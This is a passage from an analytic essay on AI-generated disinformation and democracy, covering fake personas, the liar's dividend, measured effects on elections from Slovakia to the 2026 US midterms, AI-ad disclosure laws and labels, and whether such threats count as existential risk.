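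According to the October paper by Schroeder and colleagues, models make more factual and cultural mistakes in many African languages with little digital text, which can expose a fake persona to local readers. But automated moderation is also weaker in those languages, so a platform may miss these mistakes. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes influence operators using AI personas to target diasporas in their native languages, and says that the company also uses AI for detection at scale.

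### Proving that an account belongs to a person

A platform could instead require proof that each account holder is a person. Marcus wrote in Scientific American in 2022 that systems for "anonymous, bot-resistant authentication" needed to become mandatory. Users would prove to a trusted body that they are people, and the platform would learn only that they had passed. If each person could get only one such proof per platform, an operator who wanted 1,000 personas would need the cooperation of 1,000 people, which would cost far more than buying phone confirmations for a few cents each.

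Verifying that accounts belong to real people would address false agreement more directly than fact-checking does, because the number of accounts would again give some indication of the number of people. But millions of internet users have no official identification, and checks based on faces or fingerprints create privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers may not trust any promise of anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues therefore support verified but anonymous accounts, with repeated checks because criminals can hijack an account after its owner has been verified.

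Proof of personhood also can't show that the person wrote the post or believes it. In what researchers call cyborg propaganda, real people publish material that a central AI system wrote for them. A party could send each of its supporters a different message to post under their own name. Every account would pass the check, and the supporters might agree with the party, but readers would still overestimate how many people had reached that view independently.

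### The firehose of falsehood

Marcus's original essay was more concerned with confusion than with fake consensus. He relied on a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which Christopher Paul and Miriam Matthews described Russian propaganda as a "firehose of falsehood". It comes in large volumes through many channels, it is fast and repetitive, and its makers are not committed to truth or consistency. In 2014, for example, Vladimir Putin first denied that the soldiers without insignia in Crimea were Russian and later admitted that they were.

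In Scientific American, Marcus argued that firehose propagandists want a world in which "we are unable to know what we can trust", so it doesn't matter to them if a language model contradicts itself. He therefore called unreliability a virtue. Paul and Matthews thought the method could persuade as well as confuse, partly because people assume that several sources represent several perspectives. This is the independence mistake again, and people make it only if the sources look separate and at least a little credible.

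A propagandist who only wants confusion can tolerate a model's errors but doesn't need them. Russian propagandists contradicted themselves long before they had language models. Errors hurt anyone who needs to be believed. The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines had to get articles past editors, who might have checked a made-up quotation. CopyCop's websites exposed themselves by publishing the model's notes. A swarm would be especially vulnerable to errors, because its personas have to stay consistent for months. If the retired bus driver on the fishing forum says he used to be a dentist, other members may become suspicious. Marcus's claim that unreliability is a virtue fits the firehose he described in 2022, but not the swarms he warned about in 2026, which would work better with a more consistent model.

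There is some evidence that fakes can spread doubt without deceiving people. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed versions of a fake video of Barack Obama to about 2,000 people in the UK. People were more likely to end up uncertain than misled, and those who felt uncertain had less trust in news on social media. Each participant saw one video once, so the study didn't test whether a flood of fakes would have a larger effect or whether people would get used to them.

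Lower trust in social media isn't necessarily bad for democracy. The Science paper predicts that some people will retreat into private groups or pay attention only to celebrities and politicians, leaving less room for ordinary citizens. But people might also turn to professional news organizations that take responsibility for what they publish. Simon and Altay point out that most people rely on a few familiar news sources, which makes this second outcome more plausible where those sources are good. Where the government controls the press, people who stop trusting social media may have no better source of news.

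### The liar's dividend

General doubt benefits people who have been caught doing something wrong. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). As the public learns that AI can fabricate recordings, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a real recording as a fake. The denial is the only disinformation the liar has to produce, and it can work regardless of how many fakes are in circulation, as long as people believe the recording could be one.

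In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals. Some participants also read a response, written by the researchers, in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. One type of response stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and another appealed to supporters by blaming political opponents for the story.

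Both types increased support for the politician among people of different parties when the scandal appeared as a written report. They also worked better than apologizing or saying nothing, so a politician who cares only about surviving a scandal has a reason to lie about it.

The denials were largely ineffective when participants saw the scandal on video. People seem to have believed the video over the politician. The false denials also didn't reduce general trust in the media. This is evidence against the fear that every denial weakens the public's belief in shared facts, but each participant saw only one denial, and a politician may repeat the claim for years.

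The video result may not last. The experiments predate easy public access to tools that make convincing video from a short description. By 2026 every AI tool that the Brennan Center tested could produce some convincing fake evidence of election fraud, so "that video is AI" has become a more believable excuse. The claim is also sometimes true, as it was of the video attacking James Talarico. A voter who has seen several honest politicians expose fakes has more reason to believe a dishonest one who calls a real video fake.

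### When warnings backfire

Chesney and Citron, who proposed the idea of the liar's dividend, noticed that teaching the public about deepfakes could increase it. Marcus's own warnings could have the same effect. In an early version of their swarm paper, Schroeder and colleagues accept that campaigns to alert citizens to AI manipulation may create a wariness that propagandists can exploit, though they give no data on how often this happens.

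Experiments suggest that the problem is real. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people identify manipulated videos, but made them more likely to think that real ones were fake. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar but milder effect in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They tested common remedies, including fact-checks and media-literacy advice, on about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The remedies reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

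Such a side effect can outweigh the benefit because most of the news people see is accurate. If someone reads 100 stories, 5 of them false, and a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to believe each one, the warning prevents, on average, half a false belief and nine and a half true ones. To do more good than harm by this count, it would have to reduce belief in each false story more than 19 times as much as it reduces belief in each true one. The count weights all beliefs equally, but a few false ones, for instance about a medicine, can matter more than many true ones. Still, researchers need to test warnings on true stories as well as false ones.

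Some kinds of teaching avoid this effect. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), the study of more than 200,000 fact-checked claims, reports that teaching people the tactics misleading claims have in common improved their judgement without making them more cynical. Someone who has learned to notice a missing comparison or an unnamed expert has a reason to reject some stories and accept others, instead of doubting them all after hearing only that fakes are everywhere.

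The same distinction applies to announcements about fake accounts. Some of the Chinese accounts that X found in August opposed AI data centers, as many real Americans do. If X publishes the account names, readers can discount only the posts from those accounts. But if people hear only that Chinese bots are behind opposition to data centers, a company that wants to build one can dismiss neighbors who object as bots.

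## What has been measured in elections

Nobody has yet shown that AI-made disinformation changed the result of a national election, but the usual research methods would miss the small effects that can decide a close race. Premise 5 of Marcus's argument, that disinformation damages democracy, is easiest to test on election results, but even there most of the evidence is indirect.

### Why an election effect is hard to measure

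Unlike a persuasion experiment, an election has no control group, so researchers cannot observe how the same vote would have gone without a fake recording. They seldom know which voters heard it, and voters also respond to debates, prices and hundreds of other messages in the same week.

A campaign can give researchers a control group by leaving some places without advertising for a while, but propagandists don't offer this kind of help. Before the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with Rick Perry's campaign to randomize when its television advertisements started in different parts of the state. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the advertisements clearly raised support for Perry, but that most of the effect was gone within about a week.

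The next best method is to find out what individual voters saw. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) did this for the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter posts by linking survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the accounts they followed. Exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, and 1% of users accounted for 70% of it. They found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes.

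That makes a large effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Donald Trump won the 2016 election by a combined 78,000 votes in three states, so the outcome would have been different if fewer than 3 in 1,000 voters there had switched. A study needs a huge number of people to detect a shift that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need about

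n = 2 × p(1 − p) × 7.84 / d²

people in each group, where p is the share who support the candidate. In an evenly divided electorate p is 0.5. An effect of 5 percentage points (d = 0.05) then requires about 1,600 people per group, and an effect of half a point requires about 157,000. Eady and colleagues made their comparison more precise by questioning the same people more than once, but no survey of 1,500 people could find a shift of 3 in 1,000. When researchers say they found no effect, they have usually ruled out a large effect without learning whether there was a small one. In most elections, nobody has even collected data on what individual voters saw.

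### Slovakia and the elections of 2024

Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 became the standard example of an election supposedly swung by a deepfake (a realistic fake image or recording of a real person). A recording that circulated two days before the vote seemed to capture Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, discussing with a journalist how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said the recording was fake. It appeared during a legally required pause in campaigning, which made it harder to answer. Robert Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%.

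Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia first, but pollsters conducted them after people had voted, when the recording had already been circulating for two days. The difference between the exit polls and the count is therefore a polling error and has no bearing on the recording's effect, though people who credit the recording with this result often mention the polls.

Smer won by about 148,000 votes out of 3 million. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to switch about 74,000 people, or one voter in 40, from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. That is possible, but nobody has evidence that it happened. In *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue that we can learn more about Slovakia than about AI from the case, because trust in institutions was already low and prominent politicians were spreading disinformation themselves.

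Many people expected much more of this in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries holding elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the cases that WIRED magazine had collected that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from the government. For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One video in the collection turned out to have been made with a hired actor rather than AI.

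Their analysis is good evidence that AI was rarely necessary for the fakes of 2024. It doesn't show how many votes the fakes changed, and it covers only fakes that people noticed.

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, reported finding AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. They saw no clear sign that any of the results differed from what polls had suggested. They later counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. Their report on the US election that November again found no evidence of a measurable effect on the result, but found that AI-made content had inflamed debate and amplified other disinformation. Comparing results with polls can reveal a very large effect but may not reveal a smaller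 one, because polls often miss a party's share by 2 points or more without any interference.

Ordinary political speech may have mattered more than AI-generated disinformation in 2024. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organization, notes that Trump repeatedly and falsely claimed in speeches and interviews that immigrants were being brought into the United States to vote. By October, more than half of Americans polled said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. The poll doesn't prove that Trump caused the concern, but a candidate whom every news organization covers can spread a false claim without a fake video.

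### Romania's annulled vote

On 6 December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly won with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents declassified by the president described a TikTok campaign involving about 25,000 accounts, many of which became active two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers who promoted Georgescu without saying that it was advertising.

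The court's ruling lists the undisclosed use of AI among its reasons, but the declassified documents mainly describe coordinated accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's recommendations. They don't identify any AI-made message that won Georgescu votes. Romanian journalists later reported that a mainstream party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him, which makes it even harder to say how much of his support came from a foreign operation. The case is much better evidence about the power of social media than about language models.

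The Romanian case also shows that suspected manipulation can disrupt an election even if nobody can say how many votes it changed. More than 9 million people had voted, and they had to vote again in May 2025. The authorities had barred Georgescu from running. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, won the second round with almost 54% of the vote.

### Elections elsewhere in 2025 and 2026

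Propagandists have often used deepfakes to announce that a candidate has withdrawn. The day before Buenos Aires held its city election in May 2025, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri saying that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, was dropping out and asking people to vote for President Milei's candidate. Lospennato came third with 16%, about 14 points behind the winner. In Ireland, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly leaving the race days before the presidential election of October 2025. She won with 63% of the vote. This lie suits the last days of a campaign because voters need to believe it only until the polls close. Neither race was close enough for it to change the outcome.

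In the Netherlands, two members of parliament from Geert Wilders's party ran a Facebook page that published AI-made images attacking Frans Timmermans, the leader of the left-wing alliance. Wilders apologized before the October 2025 election, in which the alliance lost seats. Timmermans then resigned as its leader. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party used AI-made videos against its main opponent, Péter Magyar, whose party won the April 2026 election. These results don't show what effect the AI material had, because without it Timmermans's alliance might still have lost seats and Magyar's party might have won by more.

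Moldova held its parliamentary election in September 2025 after a long Russian campaign that included AI-written articles. The governing pro-European party kept its majority with about 50% of the vote. The campaign failed to achieve its apparent aim, but the result doesn't show whether it reduced support for the party.

### The US midterms of November 2026

The US midterms had far more AI-made advertising than any earlier US election. Most known examples came from campaigns and political groups, not hidden propagandists. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, kept a running count.

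| Count published | Ads identified | Money spent showing them | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The May figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and the September figures come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October total comes from *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and the October share without a disclaimer comes from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

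The total rose again after the election. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90% of the ads.

These numbers are imprecise. The Wesleyan Media Project found ads by following news reports, watching for AI visuals and searching for AI disclaimers. It describes its totals as an undercount, because people can't always tell whether an ad used AI. Searching for disclaimers also makes labeled ads easier to find than unlabeled ones, so the true share without a disclaimer was probably even higher than reported. The comparison with 2024 relies on a figure of only about $50,000 for that year, which might have been larger if researchers had searched as hard then.

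The $187 million is also what campaigns paid to show the ads, not to use AI. Without AI, they would probably have spent most of it on showing other ads. According to TV Technology, the tracking company AdImpact projected $11.6 billion of political advertising for the whole cycle, so ads known to use AI accounted for about 1.6% of the projected total. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) reports over $112 million of advertising in the Texas Senate race alone between 8 and 27 September.

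The counts also combine very different uses of AI. The Express Tribune (2026) describes an ad from the Senate campaign arm of the Republican Party in which a realistic fake of James Talarico recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. PolitiFact describes another ad, by a group called Citizens for Sanity, in which a fake Talarico talks about radical feminism while a woman hurries three children past and tells them not to make eye contact. Few viewers would take that for real footage. Xinhua describes an ad that is harder to excuse, which showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

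Foreign operators were active as well, among them the Iranian and Chinese groups with AI agents and, apparently, the Russian group Storm-1516.

News organizations concluded that none of this had decided the election. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), published nine days after the vote, cites experts who thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and a loss of trust. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning to use AI in advertising. The results seem to support both articles, since the party that ran most of the AI ads suffered heavy losses and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won.

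Republicans used AI ads more than Democrats and still lost, so the ads weren't enough to win the election, but Republicans might have lost by more without them. Republicans also outspent Democrats on all Senate advertising, by $267 million to $196 million in the two weeks to 11 October according to the Wesleyan Media Project, and few people would conclude from their loss that advertising is useless. The strategists' opinion also has limited value as evidence, because people who make political ads have a professional interest in believing that the next ones will work better. The judgments about the midterms are reasonable for the overall outcome, but they can't establish whether AI ads changed the result of any particular close race.

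### From views to votes

A rough calculation shows how large an effect one fake video could plausibly have:

votes switched = views × share who are local voters × share of those who are undecided × share of the undecided who vote differently because of the video

The fake accusation against Talarico got about 850,000 views on its first day. If 20% of those views came from people who would vote in Texas, 10% of these voters were undecided, and the video changed the votes of 5% of the undecided, it would switch 850,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 850 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by 1,700. If those 850 voters stayed home instead, the margin would change by 850.

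| Case | Views | Local voters | Undecided | Vote differently | Votes switched | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide race | 850,000 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 850 | 1,700 |
| Same video, weaker effect | 850,000 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 170 | 340 |
| Ten times the views, stronger effect | 8,500,000 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 17,000 | 34,000 |
| Local race | 20,000 | 60% | 20% | 5% | 120 | 240 |

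None of these would decide an ordinary statewide race. In the 2018 Texas Senate election, which people considered close, Ted Cruz beat Beto O'Rourke by about 215,000 votes. To reverse that result at the percentages in the first row, the video would have had to reach 21.5 million Texas voters, more than the state has.

A fake could, however, change the result of a very close race. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, and a fake with the effect in the first row could have reversed that. Adam Gray won a seat in Congress from California by 187 votes in 2024. The local video in the last row would have been enough to change that result, although it has only 20,000 views. In Romania's annulled vote, only about 2,700 votes separated the second candidate, who would have advanced to the runoff, from the third.

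The inputs are guesses, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. A view may last only a second, some people watch twice, and some "viewers" may be bots. But a false story can also reach people who never see the video, through news reports and conversations. The video could also backfire if voters sympathize with the victim.

### Small effects and close races

Five voters in a hundred is a generous assumption by the standards of campaign research. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, combined 49 field experiments on methods such as visits, calls and mail. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election was zero. Contact long before the vote could persuade people, but the effect usually faded before election day. The researchers found some exceptions,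 including campaigns that made the effort to identify persuadable voters when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position. Contact was also more persuasive in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where people can't simply follow their party.

This fits the finding that chatbots shift opinions less when voters already know the candidates well. It also suggests that primaries, local contests and referendums are the most vulnerable elections.

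The usual reply is that small effects can decide close elections. In 2024 Republicans won the House of Representatives by 220 seats to 215, and they won their three closest seats by a combined total of about 7,300 votes. If about 3,700 Republican voters in those districts had voted Democratic instead, Democrats would have won the chamber. An average effect of zero across 49 experiments doesn't rule out a shift of that size. The experiments also tested ordinary campaigning, and a false accusation of sexual assault may affect voters more than a leaflet about taxes.

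Disinformation that moves only a few thousand votes can decide a close election, but so can almost anything else that moves as many, including the weather and the candidates' own mistakes. A propagandist also has to guess which races will be close, get most of the attention there, and avoid provoking a response that wins the votes back. Disinformation could tip an occasional election under these conditions, but the existence of close races is no reason to expect it to do so regularly.

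Propagandists gain more from timing than from volume. Perry's advertisements lost most of their effect within about a week, so the effect of early propaganda is likely to fade before the vote. A fake that appears two days before the vote has little time to fade, and fact-checkers have little time to publish a response that reaches voters before they vote.

### What disclosure laws require

The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, as Bode and Groome note, though the Federal Communications Commission has banned AI-generated voices in automated calls. According to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, 26 states had laws on political deepfakes as of December 2025, most of which require disclosure of AI use or ban deepfakes shortly before an election. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated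 political ads*, blame the many ads without a disclaimer on this patchwork of laws, under which an ad may need a label in one state but not in another.

Even where a law applies, campaigns can dispute what it covers. Many states treat satire more leniently, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Democrats in New York asked officials to investigate an AI ad by a Republican candidate for governor because it lacked a label saying it was deceptive. The candidate replied that the ad was satire. Campaigns can also comply with a label that few viewers notice. The Republican ad in which Talarico recites old posts carried the words "AI-generated" in small type in a corner.

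US courts have been skeptical of stricter rules because the Constitution strongly protects political speech. In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video using an AI-generated voice, challenged two new California laws. The social network X and others later joined the case. One law would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. In August 2025 the federal judge John Mendez ruled that it conflicted with a national law protecting platforms from liability for what users post. The other law banned the distribution of deceptive AI material around elections. Mendez, who had earlier called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", struck it down for violating freedom of speech. It would have required parodies to carry a label in type so large that it would have filled the screen on Kohls's video.

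Minnesota's ban survived an early challenge in January 2025. The judge refused to suspend it because one plaintiff had waited too long to sue and the other, again Kohls, made parodies that the law probably didn't cover. The judge also excluded a statement that the state's lawyers had submitted from an expert on misinformation. It cited nonexistent articles, which the expert had unwittingly taken from ChatGPT.

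The EU relies more on transparency. Article 50 of its AI Act, which started to apply in August 2026, requires companies to mark the output of their AI systems in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market got extra time to comply. Organizations that publish deepfakes must say so, with a lighter duty for obvious satire and art. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything.

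These rules can influence parties, companies and publishers, which are identifiable and have money and reputations to lose. They do little to restrain a covert operator working abroad with an open-weight model. Disclosure laws would have affected many of the ads in Wesleyan's count, but probably not the fake accuser of Talarico.

### Whether labels work

A label can be a visible notice or a technical mark. The main technical standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record to a file, showing which tool made the file and how it was edited. The signature lets software detect tampering with the record, but a screenshot doesn't keep the record. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the image or sound itself. It survives copying better than an attached record does, though enough editing can damage it.

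Neither helps if the platform doesn't show the information. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin.

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines with nearly 5,000 people in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024). The label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, though only by about a third as much as labeling a headline "false". Because an AI label identifies the tool and not whether the content is true, a newspaper that uses AI for an accurate translation may lose as much credibility as a propagandist.

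Labelling content as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Most participants believed what they were told about the author, but the arguments persuaded both groups about equally. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found a similar result with video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. People who saw a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing still relied on it when judging that person, even when they had been specifically warned that it was fake and believed the warning.

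Campaigns have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, whatever effect disclosure has on the message. In an experiment at New York University, Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues found that AI disclaimers on attack ads made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the ad, so a campaign that labels its ads honestly may do worse than one that hides its use of AI. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a survey of campaign consultants in which 20% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans said it would be ethical to produce an entire ad with AI without telling the public.

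Partial labeling may also make unlabeled fakes more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people became more likely to believe false headlines without one. If viewers learn to expect a label on AI-made political ads, they could also become more likely to believe the ads without one. More than 70% of AI-made political ads had no label in 2026.

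## Whether a threat to democracy is an existential threat

Disinformation could destroy a democracy without endangering humanity, so step 6 of the argument doesn't follow from the five premises. The most plausible case for step 6 is that disinformation is one of many conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, but nobody has shown that this effect is large.

### Three claims that sound alike

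Someone who calls disinformation an existential threat may mean that it could end a democracy, cause an existential catastrophe, or make such a catastrophe from another cause more likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made existential risk an academic subject in 2002, defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a shorter definition by another philosopher, Toby Ord, of a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, both definitions cover a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. But the damage has to be permanent and affect humanity as a whole.

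German democracy ended in 1933, and the dictatorship that replaced it murdered millions of people and started a war that killed tens of millions. This was not an existential catastrophe by either definition, because humanity recovered. West Germany was a democracy again by 1949.

An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe, or weakens people's ability to respond to one, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of humanity alive but could push the countries involved to build or use weapons that would kill most people.

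The word "existential" makes these claims easy to confuse. "An existential threat to democracy" normally means a threat to democracy's existence, but when shortened to "an existential threat", it sounds like a threat to everyone's existence. "Doom" is just as ambiguous. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) calls it a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to machines escaping human control.

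People also move from one claim to the other by linking together things that "could" happen. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus suggested that terrorists using language models, perhaps helped by mass propaganda, could bring about a nuclear war or release a pathogen worse than COVID-19. In an interview that June, reported in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he gave the example of someone using AI to manipulate markets, a country wrongly blaming Russia, and the dispute escalating into nuclear war. Every step in these scenarios is possible, but a reader still doesn't know whether the chance of the final outcome is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million.

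Marcus stopped short of calling the threat to democracy existential. He wrote in March that people might not literally be "wiped from the earth" and that nobody knew how likely any of this was. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention scholars who go further and consider threats to the information ecosystem an existential risk in their own right, because they could lead to a world like that of George Orwell's *1984*, where truth no longer means anything. Such a world would meet Ord's definition only if it included nearly everyone and lasted forever, and a loss of respect for truth guarantees neither.

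### Where Marcus stands on extinction

Marcus has repeatedly warned that democracy is in danger while doubting that AI will wipe out humanity. In a June 2023 interview, he said he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios weren't concrete enough (Jammot (2023), in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He also predicted that elections would go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. However, CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) notes that he did not sign the one-sentence statement, published a week before the interview, that named extinction as a risk.

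He took the same position in his book *Taming Silicon Valley*. eWeek quotes a passage in which he doubts that AI will "cause literal extinction". It also cites an interview in which he said his biggest worry about ChatGPT and similar models was the threat to democracy from automatically generated misinformation and deepfakes.

His estimate has risen since, though not because of disinformation. In May 2025 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, and *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* describes the dispute as being over whether the probability of doom is about 50% or less than 1%. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus put it at "maybe 3%". Elon Musk's company had just released Grok 4, and Marcus feared that a powerful and reckless person might give a poorly controlled AI access to robots and weapons. Influence over the world's information was only one of eleven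 ingredients he listed for such a disaster. He still expected people to survive because they are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that even a superintelligent machine that wanted power would not necessarily be able to kill everyone, and that he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how it would. But on the podcast The Good Fight he argued that AI superior to humans may eventually pose a serious threat to humanity.

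Marcus uses p(doom) to mean the probability of literal extinction, whereas Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A person could think extinction very unlikely and still worry about a permanent collapse or dictatorship, so his estimates leave open how likely he thinks those outcomes are. In March 2023 he described a scenario in which propaganda helps terrorists start a nuclear war. This comes closest to the idea of a risk factor, though he didn't use the term.

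### How small harms could add up

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that one could also build up gradually, from harms that people usually class as social problems. The argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI causes many separate harms, none of them large enough to endanger humanity.
2. These harms spread between the economy, politics and the military, and make one another worse.
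3. As the damage grows, societies become less able to repair it.
4. Beyond some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would survive causes a collapse.
5. The world never recovers.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, small laboratories are using AI to design deadlier pathogens, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too suspicious of one another to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

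In this story, disinformation makes the blackout harder to recover from but doesn't cause it, which is a more believable role than ending civilization directly. But so much else goes wrong that the same world might collapse even if its citizens had perfectly accurate news, so the story can't show how much disinformation contributes.

Premise 3 carries most of the weight, as a simple model shows. Suppose that new harms add h units of damage to a society each year, and that the society repairs a fraction r of its existing damage in the same time. The damage then levels off at

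damage = h / r

If a society suffers 2 units of new damage a year and repairs 20% of its accumulated damage each year, the total never rises above 10 units. If the repair rate falls to 5%, the limit rises to 40. Small harms therefore add up to a disaster if they arrive faster than before or weaken a society's ability to repair itself, not merely because there are many of them. Kasirzadeh's argument depends heavily on the second possibility.

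Some historical evidence suggests that democracies can recover from decline. In *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues studied periods since 1900 in which countries became less democratic. About half of these declines later reversed, and about 90% of the reversals restored democracy to its earlier level or a higher one. In Hungary, which the European Parliament declared was no longer a full democracy in 2022, voters removed Viktor Orbán's party from power in April 2026 after it had governed since 2010.

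But half of the declines did not reverse, and countries that recovered often had stable neighbors to trade with and learn from. If AI damaged most countries at once, they might have no such help. Kasirzadeh responds similarly to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, arguing that today's world is much more tightly connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence for premise 2 but some evidence against premise 5, because economies and supply chains recovered within a few years.

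Another objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that regulators should watch for early warning signs, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that a threshold exists or how close the world is to it. Kasirzadeh leaves both questions to future research, including computer simulations.

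### Disinformation as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue more modestly that existing AI could magnify dangers researchers already recognize, even if nobody ever builds a machine with human-level intelligence. Stopping a pandemic requires people to accept quarantines, masks and vaccines, which they are less likely to do if they distrust the authorities. Dealing with climate change requires the public and politicians to agree on what the danger is. Polarization can also make elected representatives unwilling to compromise, which makes laws against any large danger harder to pass. If AI spreads disinformation and deepens polarization, it weakens the response to all these dangers.

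Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had made a related argument in 2020, in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. A society in a crisis has to find out what is happening, agree on what to do and act in time. Seger and colleagues call the protection of this ability epistemic security. A country might develop an effective vaccine, for example, and still fail to stop a disease because too few people believe the vaccine is safe. On this view, any particular lie matters less than the damage disinformation does to a society's ability to make sound decisions together, which every emergency requires.

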